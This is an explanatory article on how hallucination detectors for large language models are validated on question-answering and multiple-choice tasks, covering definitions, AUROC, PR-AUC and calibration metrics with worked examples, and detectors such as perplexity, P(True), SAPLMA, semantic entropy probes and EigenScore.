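# Validating hallucination detectors on question answering and multiple-choice tasks

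## What hallucination detectors do and how they are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, which should be higher when the answer is false than when it is true. Validating a detector means testing how reliably its scores follow this pattern. Researchers mostly do this on questions with known answers. The result depends a good deal on what they count as a hallucination and which statistic they report.

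A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The software usually samples, meaning that it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples from the probabilities unchanged. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and many detectors start from this number.

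### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage in a summary that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, it came to mean a false statement about the world.

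These senses can conflict. Suppose the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where Holmes lives. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is telling the truth but contradicting the supplied text. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while someone who studies open questions would not. Liu and colleagues want testers to state which body of facts they check answers against, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to those facts. For the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the official record, which lists Jon Fosse. An answer naming Haruki Murakami is therefore a hallucination, even if the rest of the sentence describes Murakami's novels accurately.

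*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a factuality hallucination as a false statement about the world and a faithfulness hallucination as a departure from the supplied text or instructions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which lack support in the supplied text, and extrinsic ones, which lack support in what the model should have seen in its training data. Older work on summaries used "extrinsic" for a claim that nobody can verify from the source, so the term's meaning depends on the paper.

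Errors can also be arbitrary or consistent, a distinction that applies across all of these and matters more for detectors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. By contrast, a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data gives the same wrong answer every time. A detector that asks the question again and compares the replies has a chance of catching the first kind of error but very little chance of catching the second.

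Most tests on question answering ignore these distinctions and record only whether the answer matches the reference answer. Agnimo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for this, noting that most scored detectors against correctness or general quality without an explicit criterion for hallucination. Even Farquhar and colleagues, who set out to catch confabulations, labelled every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors. They describe their results as a lower bound on how well their method finds confabulations. That is reasonable for confabulations, but for a user who wants a warning about any error, the method performs only as well as measured. The labelling also misses some confabulations, because a model that alternates between G12C and G12D is marked correct when it happens to give the right one.

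### What the tester can see

Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's text, so detectors compare repeated answers or prompt the model to rate its confidence. With token-probability access, the tester also sees the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens, which some commercial services return on request. With hidden-state access, the tester can read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the input text and producing the next token. This requires running the model oneself, so it is impossible for models whose owners have not released them.

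Authors do not agree on names for these levels, and most of the confusion is over the middle one. One example is P(True), a detector that measures confidence as the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. The table compares the terms used by Kang and colleagues and Agnimo and colleagues with those in two other papers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tests combinations of detectors on closed models.

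| Work | Token probabilities | Hidden states | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | gray-box | white-box | gray-box |
| Kang and colleagues | gray-box | white-box | black-box |
| Chauhan and colleagues | white-box | none tested | white-box |
| Agnimo and colleagues | white-box | white-box | white-box |

So the same detector appears under all three names. Calling it black-box is partly justified, since a tester without access to probabilities can ask the question many times and count the replies, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4, asking ten times at temperature 1. Other usage is harder to justify. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) applies "black-box" to commercial interfaces that return probabilities for perhaps the 15 most likely tokens at each position, while the paper introducing the software package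 *UQLM* (2025) calls every method based on token probabilities "white-box".

Chauhan and colleagues found that combining "white-box" scores computed from a single answer brought limited benefit. Those scores were based on token probabilities, and the study did not examine hidden states. But a reader used to the terminology of *OpenHalDet* could easily take the finding as evidence that hidden states are of little use.

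### The standard test

Nearly every validation study follows the same procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues describe theirs in enough detail to serve as a specimen.

The tester first chooses questions. Farquhar and colleagues used five existing datasets, including TriviaQA (general trivia) and BioASQ (life sciences), and drew 400 test questions at random from each. Some of these datasets come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The error rate in such a test therefore depends partly on the tester's choices.

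Next, the researchers instructed the model to answer each question in a single brief but complete sentence. For each question, they generated one answer at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and ten more at temperature 1 for the detectors that compare samples. Some test sets instead supply answers that other people or programs wrote, so the detector judges text that the tested model may never have produced.

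Each answer then needs a label marking it correct or incorrect, which the tester uses to score the detector. Here GPT-4 acted as an LLM judge. Given the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, it replied yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same. Li and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, label each answer as one of three types (correct, hallucination or abstention) and dropped the abstentions before scoring. Dropping them is reasonable, but if a model declines the hardest questions, its detector is tested only on the easier ones. The choice of judge or matching rule can also change the final scores.

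The detector then scores each answer. It may use the question, the answer and whatever else its access level allows, but never the reference. Li and colleagues store the answers, extra samples, token probabilities and hidden states once and run every detector on the same stored data, so that differences between detectors never arise because the model happened to answer differently. Detectors that learn from labelled examples need a separate portion of the data for training. Li and colleagues use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the test. The last step is to summarize the scores and labels in one statistic, nearly always AUROC.

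Questions are either open-ended or multiple-choice. One open-ended example from TriviaQA-style testing, given by Farquhar and colleagues, is "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" The model may reply "Portugal" or "Fado is the national music of Portugal", and a person or program has to recognise that these are the same answer. A multiple-choice version would add the options (A) Spain, (B) Portugal, (C) Italy and (D) Greece, so the tester would only have to compare letters. The model's probabilities for the four letters also form a distribution over the possible answers, whereas in the open-ended version the probability of "Portugal" is spread over every way of phrasing it. However, a blind guess among four options is right one time in four, so some answers labelled "correct" will be guesses. Li and colleagues separate the two formats, using ARC-Challenge (school science)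 and CommonsenseQA as multiple-choice sets and TriviaQA and TruthfulQA as open-ended ones.

### AUROC, worked by hand

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher detector score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model answers six questions, three of them wrongly, and the detector gives the wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the right ones 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three right ones, while the one at 0.3 scores higher only than the right answer at 0.1. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1.0. Anything below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

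The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which describes the same quantity as an area on a graph. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged (vertical axis) against the share of right answers flagged (horizontal axis) as the threshold above which answers are flagged is lowered. In the example, the curve rises to two thirds before any right answer is flagged, stays level until two of the three right answers are flagged, and then rises to 1. The area under it is again 7/9.

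A score of 0.78 is respectable compared with published results. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for their method over 30 combinations of model and task, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the average in the literature at about 0.71.

AUROC is popular because it requires no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. A tester can therefore compare a detector that returns percentages with one that returns entropies, which can exceed 1. AUROC also does not depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets but misleading for predicting how a detector will perform in use.

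### What AUROC hides

A detector might, at a given threshold, catch 80% of wrong answers and falsely flag 20% of right ones. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, it flags 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so only about 31% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model gets 50 of 100 wrong on a harder set of questions and the detector's rates stay the same, it flags 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the detector outputs only "flag" or "no flag", its AUROC is 0.80 in both cases.

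When testers choose hard questions, or withhold the passages that would make them easy, a larger share of the detector's flags will be correct than in everyday use where the model errs less often. The difference can be large even when AUROC is excellent. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image-analysis software, includes a simulation with a rare target in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision, which accounts for rarity, is 0.32.

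PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is usually computed as average precision. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that are flagged. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each wrong answer when answers are ranked from highest score to lowest. For the six answers above, these values are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which gives a mean of 0.87. A detector that gives every answer the same score gets a PR-AUC equal to the error rate, here 0.5. If there were nine right answers instead of one at each of the scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, errors would make up 10% of the total. AUROC would stay at 0.78, but PR-AUC would fall to 0.71 because the third wrong answer would rank below 18 right ones. The PR-AUC of a detector that gives every answer the same score would fall to 0.1. PR-AUC is therefore useful to someone who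 plans to check flagged answers by hand and wants to know how much of that work will be wasted.

Papers differ on which class they treat as positive when computing PR-AUC. Agnimo and colleagues use the errors, as in the calculation above, while Kang and colleagues describe PR-AUC as a measure of how well a method ranks correct answers first. If 10% of answers are errors, a detector no better than chance would score 0.10 with errors as the positive class and 0.90 with correct answers, so PR-AUC figures from different papers may not be comparable.

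*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that PR-AUC is not always a better statistic than AUROC when errors are rare, contrary to a common belief. Swapping two neighbouring answers that are ranked in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but it improves PR-AUC more near the top. PR-AUC therefore suits a reviewer who has time to check only the twenty most suspicious answers. It suits a hospital poorly if the main danger there is a wrong answer that gets a low score and goes unchecked. The choice between the two statistics should depend on how the detector will be used, because the rarity of errors is not enough to decide it.

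### Whether the number means what it says

A detector can rank answers well and still return numbers that nobody should read as probabilities. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency: among answers with a stated 20% chance of being wrong, about 20% should be wrong. The common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the N answers into M bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of answers that are wrong, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

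$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share wrong in bin } m-\text{average score in bin } m\,\bigr|$$

Most papers write the formula with confidence and accuracy instead of score and errors, which is equivalent if confidence is one minus the score.

For example, a detector might score ten answers, five wrong and five right, by giving each wrong answer a 30% chance of being wrong and each right answer a 20% chance. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, since every wrong answer ranks above every right one. But the answers at 30% are always wrong, a gap of 0.70, and the answers at 20% are never wrong, a gap of 0.20, so the ECE is 0.45. A user who trusted these probabilities would accept all ten answers. A second detector gives every answer a 50% chance. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion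 in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that predicting the overall accuracy every time, as this detector does, is enough to push ECE towards zero. It contrasts ECE with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right). The Brier score is lowest only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. It does not measure ranking alone, though. On these ten answers, the second detector gets 0.25 and the first, despite its perfect ranking, gets a slightly worse 0.265.

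*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that the confidence of models from several families separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. This is often easy to fix. A tester with some labelled answers can fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed error rates. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that rescaling does not change AUROC if it preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot help a detector that puts the answers in the wrong order. Chauhan and colleagues, whose combined detectors learn from labelled answers, report an ECE of no more than 0.06 for the best combination in each setting. ECE matters to a user who will act on the number itself, for instance by deciding that a 5% risk is acceptable for a quiz but too high for a prescription.

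### Withholding answers

The remaining use is selective answering, in which the system withholds its least certain answers. The operator wants to know how accurate the remaining answers are and how many were withheld. With the six answers from the AUROC example, accuracy starts at 50%. Withholding the answer scored 0.9 raises it to 60%, and also withholding the one scored 0.6 raises it to 75%. Withholding the answers scored 0.5 and 0.4, which are both right, leaves one right answer and one wrong one, so accuracy falls back to 50%. The wrong answer scored 0.3 is a confident error, and a stricter threshold does not remove it until almost no answers are left.

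Farquhar and colleagues measure the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which they call AURAC. It rises with both the accuracy of the underlying model and the quality of the detector, so it is a poor basis for comparing detectors tested on different models. The prediction-rejection ratio, which Agnimo and colleagues use, corrects for much of the effect of model accuracy. It divides the detector's improvement over withholding answers at random by the improvement a perfect detector would achieve. A value of 1 means the detector matches a perfect one, 0 means it is no better than random withholding, and a negative value means it is worse.

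Seen this way, the detector from the base-rate example looks more useful. Withholding the 26 answers it flagged leaves 74, of which 2 are wrong, so the error rate drops from 10% to under 3%. However, this also withholds 18 right answers. The loss is much larger with a more error-prone model. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers.

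## Detectors that read token probabilities and hidden states

The simplest detectors use numbers that the model already computes while it writes. One is the probability of the whole answer. For an answer y of T tokens to a question x, with each token's probability depending on x and on the tokens before it, this is

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. A detector reports either one minus this number, 0.64, or its negative logarithm, 1.02, as the hallucination score. Both scores rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

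### Length and perplexity

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token makes it smaller. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.35, which is lower than that of a one-token answer at 0.5. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that this penalises a long answer relative to a short one with the same meaning.

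A sentence's length and spelling can affect its probability more than its truth does. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) computed the probability that OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, gives to some hand-written statements. The false "Humans don't need water" was about 400,000 times as probable as a longer true sentence about H2O being essential for humans. Misspelling Kevin Durant's name in a true sentence about basketball made it billions of times less probable than the false claim that Durant plays baseball. With the name spelled correctly, the basketball sentence was about 60 times as probable as the baseball one. Sequence probability can therefore help to choose between two nearly identical sentences, but it is a poor way to compare answers to different questions.

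The usual remedy is to average over tokens. The geometric mean of the three probabilities above is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Perplexity is one divided by this mean:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)^{-1/T}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{T}\Bigr)$$

The perplexity in this example is 1.41, as if the model had been choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens at each step. Some papers leave out the exponential. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, calls the average negative logarithm "perplexity", which would be 0.34 here. Both versions rank the answers in the same order, but a threshold chosen for one does not work for the other.

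Averaging also has a drawback, because most tokens in a sentence are uninformative about whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.5 when asked which country's national music is fado. As a one-word answer, "Portugal" has a geometric mean of 0.5. If the model instead writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal", the first six words mostly repeat the question and might have probabilities of 0.99 each. Counting each word as one token, the geometric mean rises to 0.90, even though the probability of "Portugal" is still 0.5. The joint probability falls only slightly, to 0.47.

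Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that perplexity did best among the detectors they compared on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, and badly on two datasets with longer answers. One alternative is to use the lowest token probability in the answer, which is 0.5 in both versions of the fado reply. Bouchard and Chauhan found that this worked very well on the short factual questions of NQ-Open but poorly on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. That may be because a long answer has many places where an unlikely token is harmless. Other detectors, including MARS and TokenSAR in the survey by Kang and colleagues, give more weight to tokens that carry the answer or its meaning.

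### Token entropy

Sequence probability uses only the tokens that the software picked. Token entropy also takes account of the alternatives. For each position it measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary V, and the detector then averages over positions:

$$\bar H(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid y_{<t},x)\log p(v\mid y_{<t},x)$$

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one alternative has the other half, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If fifty alternatives share the other half equally, the entropy is 2.65. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it uses only the chosen token's probability. Whether the second case is more likely to be an error depends on what the alternatives are, and the entropy is the same for fifty wrong cities as for fifty ways of starting the same sentence. Calculating entropy exactly also requires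 the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services that return probabilities usually give only the top few.

"Entropy" has a second meaning in this literature. Kang and colleagues use it for a detector that samples several answers, calculates the mean negative log-probability per token for each answer, and averages these values across the answers. Chen and colleagues call this length-normalised entropy. Unlike mean token entropy, which needs only the answer under test, this method requires running the model repeatedly.

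### One meaning in several wordings

All of these scores have a weakness on open-ended questions, where a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the capital of France, which can be answered with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A model might give these wordings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It is certain of the city, yet no single wording has a probability above 0.4. A second model that always replies in one word might give Paris and Lyon a probability of 0.5 each. Sequence probability makes the second model look more confident. Token entropy does too, because at the first token it is higher for the model that knows the answer (1.09) than for the one that is guessing (0.69).

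Length normalisation does not separate uncertainty about phrasing from uncertainty about the fact. If "It's Paris" has three tokens and the model is uncertain only about how to begin, the token probabilities might be 0.3, 1 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0.67. If the model is certain to begin with "It's" but gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.3, the geometric mean is also 0.67.

Testers can reduce the problem by asking for very short answers or by using multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy addresses it directly by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Asking the model a second question with only two possible answers also avoids the problem, and takes less compute than semantic entropy.

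### P(True)

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's study of its own models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. The researchers found that these models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and wanted to use this ability to check free-form answers. They first tried replacing one option with "none of the above", which made both accuracy and calibration worse. They then turned each answer into a true-or-false question.

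The tester first has the model answer the question, then writes a second prompt that repeats the question, presents the reply as a "proposed answer", and offers the choices (A) True and (B) False. This prompt ends where the model would write its choice, and the tester reads the probability of "(A)" there without generating any more text. The hallucination score is one minus this probability. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should get similar scores, because the score is based on whether the model rates the claim as true rather than on how likely it is to use that wording.

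Kadavath and colleagues found that the basic version of P(True), with no worked examples in the prompt, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. One reason may be that a model's own errors are, almost by definition, claims that it rates as plausible. Adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them clearly improved results on short answers, with a smaller improvement on long solutions and code.

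The method also needs a capable model. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. When Azaria and Mitchell tried something similar on the much smaller OPT-6.7b, the model favoured "true" regardless of the statement. Even after they corrected for this and supplied examples, it classified only about 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

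Later papers use the name for several different procedures. The version that Kossen and colleagues tested puts sampled answers and examples with known correctness in the prompt, so it needs labels and ten extra answers per question. Li and colleagues tell the model to act as a strict teacher and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". They use the probability of that verdict if it is available, and otherwise score the written verdict as 0 or 1, which leaves many answers tied. A poor result for one of these versions is weak evidence about the others.

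### SAPLMA

The remaining detectors need access to hidden states. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for that token. In OPT-6.7b, there are 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token, but the hidden states may contain information that is missing from those probabilities. A tester can train a probe to look for this information.

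Azaria and Mitchell built a probe called SAPLMA, short for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and companies, each labelled true or false. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, for example changing hydrogen's atomic number to 34. They fed each statement to the model and saved the final token's hidden state at a chosen layer, by which point the model had processed the whole sentence. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from this state. To test a new statement, the tester gives the network the hidden state from the same layer and position, and it returns a probability that the statement is true.

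A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layer to focus on predicting the next token and the early layers on low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle to the end. On topics left out of training, the best layer for OPT-6.7b was the 20th, with an average accuracy of 71%. For Llama 2 7B, another 32-layer model, it was the 16th, with 83%. When OPT-6.7b wrote the statements itself, the 28th layer did best, and Azaria and Mitchell could not explain why. Since nobody can predict the best layer, it has to be tuned. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses SAPLMA, picks the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data. A tester who tries several layers on the test answers and reports the best one will overstate how well the probe works.

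The probe was trained on supplied statements, most of them built from a template, and its accuracy fell when it was tested on the model's own sentences. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, accuracy was 64% in the best layer, although the AUROC was 0.76. The probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when only about half were. When the researchers used some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The threshold therefore caused part of the error, and a user could not have corrected it without labelled answers from the same source.

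SAPLMA was much less sensitive to wording than sequence probability. It gave the sentence with Durant's name misspelled a 71% chance of being true, but gave only 5% to the claim that Durant is a "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player.

Many later studies train the probe on a model's answers to test questions instead of on ready-made statements. Li and colleagues train a separate probe for each dataset, using the model's final layer by default and a probe with two hidden layers instead of three. This training data includes examples of the errors that appear in the test, but it lacks the safeguard of the original design, which kept the test topic out of training.

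### Semantic entropy probes

Correctness labels are expensive to collect and depend on facts outside the model. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained a "semantic entropy probe" to predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning if someone asked the question again.

For each training question, the model writes one answer by always taking the most likely token, and the tester saves a hidden state. The model then writes ten more answers at temperature 1. A second model groups these by meaning, and the tester computes the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The tester labels each question "high" or "low" entropy, using the threshold that keeps the values within each class as close together as possible. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers into a probability, and it is trained to predict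 this label. Once trained, it needs only the hidden state from a single pass, with no sampling.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes that read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and others that read it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The question probes were only slightly worse, so a system could decline a question before generating a reply. Across models and datasets, the answer probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in the better layers. That figure measures agreement with the entropy label and doesn't directly measure how well the probes detect errors.

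To check that the probe was tracking uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never seen a question with a passage during training. Because the questions were the same, this is good evidence that the probe had learned more than which questions are hard. It could still have been responding to the presence of a passage, since the experiment as described did not test irrelevant passages.

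Like semantic entropy, the probe is unlikely to catch an error that the model repeats every time. Training on entropy has the advantage that entropy is a property of the model itself. Kossen and colleagues found that, on kinds of question absent from training, their probes detected errors better than probes trained on correctness, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher depending on the model. The two types of probe performed about equally on familiar kinds of question.

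The "SEP" in *OpenHalDet* is a different detector. Li and colleagues list it as trained on semantic entropy, but they describe the implementation as a logistic regression trained on "hallucination" and "correct" labels. The detector also joins the hidden states from both reading positions. Its results therefore show how well a simple correctness probe works and do not test training on entropy.

### EigenScore

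EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced, needs no training. It compares the hidden states of several answers to the same question, on the assumption that answers with the same meaning have similar states.

The model writes K answers, ten in the original experiments. From each one the tester takes the hidden state of the last token in the middle layer. A K-by-K covariance matrix Σ then records how closely each pair of states varies together. The score is

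$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where I is the identity matrix, α is a small constant (0.001) that keeps the logarithm finite, and the λ's are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. The eigenvalues show how much the states vary along separate directions. If all the answers have nearly the same state, one eigenvalue is large and the others are close to zero, which makes the average logarithm very low.

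For example, suppose there are two answers and the researchers have scaled both hidden states to a variance of 1. If the states are identical, their covariance is also 1, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.11. If the states are unrelated, the covariance is 0, both eigenvalues are 1.001, and the score is about 0. A covariance of 0.5 gives −0.14. A higher score means more disagreement, and so more reason to suspect a hallucination.

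Unlike semantic entropy, this method does not need a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing, and it allows for degrees of similarity. But the formula responds to any difference between the hidden states, including differences in wording, so it measures meaning only to the extent that the chosen state represents it. Implementations again differ. Li and colleagues use five answers instead of ten, and average the last-layer states of the saved tokens instead of using the final token's state from the middle layer.

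Chen and colleagues also tried to catch errors that a model makes consistently. They clipped extreme values in the second-to-last layer during generation, hoping to reduce the model's overconfidence so that its answers would vary more. Clipping changes the model being tested, and Kang and colleagues left it out of their version.

EigenScore's main drawback is that it requires generating extra answers, which later methods are designed to avoid. LLM-Check, as described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), applies a similar covariance calculation to the tokens of a single answer. *D-Score* (2026) also uses the hidden states from one pass, without a trained classifier.

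### What each detector needs and what it measures

The table lists what each detector requires in its original form. "None" in the last column assumes that the tester saved the probabilities or hidden states while the model generated the answer. If the answer came from elsewhere, the tester has to run the model on the text once to get them.

| Detector | Access | Correctness labels | Extra model runs per answer |
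|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Mean token entropy | Token probabilities for the whole vocabulary | None | None |
| P(True), basic | Token probabilities | None | One pass over a short prompt |
| P(True) with sampled answers | Token probabilities | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Several answers and one pass |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Thousands of labelled statements | None |
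| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None, but ten sampled answers per training question | None |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | None | Ten answers |

Sequence probability, perplexity and token entropy measure a model's confidence in the wording of its answer. They work as hallucination detectors to the extent that uncertainty about the wording reflects uncertainty about the fact, which it does more often in short answers. P(True) measures confidence in what the answer says, however it is worded, and so does EigenScore if similar hidden states indicate similar meanings. A semantic entropy probe predicts this kind of confidence from a single answer.

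SAPLMA measures how closely a hidden state resembles those of statements labelled false. The resemblance may come from something like an internal record of truth, as Azaria and Mitchell believe, or from any other feature that correlated with falsehood in the training data. Kossen and colleagues suggest, for example, that a correctness probe may learn to recognise a subject on which the model often fails, which would not help with questions on other subjects. Their own probes were open to a similar objection on BioASQ, the only one of their datasets with many yes-or-no questions. These questions tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which retrained SAPLMA and tested it on altered versions of the statements, concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial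 resemblance.

An older experiment by Kadavath and colleagues shows how much a learned signal can depend on its training questions. They trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.86 on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, but 0.61 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. The LAMBADA figure rose to 0.85 only when they included LAMBADA and other tasks in the training. To test whether the model was learning how hard questions are in general rather than which ones it could answer, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

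## Detectors that compare repeated answers or ask the model

A tester who sees only a model's text can ask the same question several times and compare the replies. This assumes that the replies will agree in meaning, even if the wording varies, when the model has learned the answer, and will differ when it is guessing. Asking the model, or a second model, whether the answer is right takes less compute.

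Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found some support for the assumption that a model's repeated answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. They had the 30-billion-parameter OPT model answer 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The ten answers contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong, and 1.89 when it got it right. On CoQA, where the model has a passage to read, the gap was smaller (1.77 against 1.27).

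Detectors that look for disagreement between repeated answers can fail in two ways. First, a model may repeat the same wrong answer, as often happens on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on these questions. Second, a question may have many right answers. A model that knows all seven continents will probably vary its answer when asked to name one, and the detector will treat this as uncertainty. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 131 such questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

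### Lexical similarity and SelfCheckGPT

The simplest comparison looks only at words. Lexical similarity is the average overlap between all pairs of the M sampled answers:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{ROUGE-L}(s_i,s_j)$$

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and converts its length to a score between 0 and 1. A low average score across repeated answers means that the answers differ, which detectors treat as a sign of hallucination.

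Scores based on shared words can misjudge whether full-sentence answers agree. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" share five of their six words and score 0.83. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" score only 0.29, although they agree. Asking for one-word answers helps, as does comparing meanings, for which Bouchard and Chauhan list several methods. One converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the embeddings are. Another uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. This method averages the probability that the answer under test does not contradict each of the others.

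A single score is of little use for a long answer that mixes true and false sentences, so SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the detector compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the other answers. If a biography says someone was born in Leeds and eight of ten other generated biographies name different cities, that sentence gets a high hallucination score. Variants of the method compare the texts by shared word sequences, by embeddings, or by writing multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answering them from each text.

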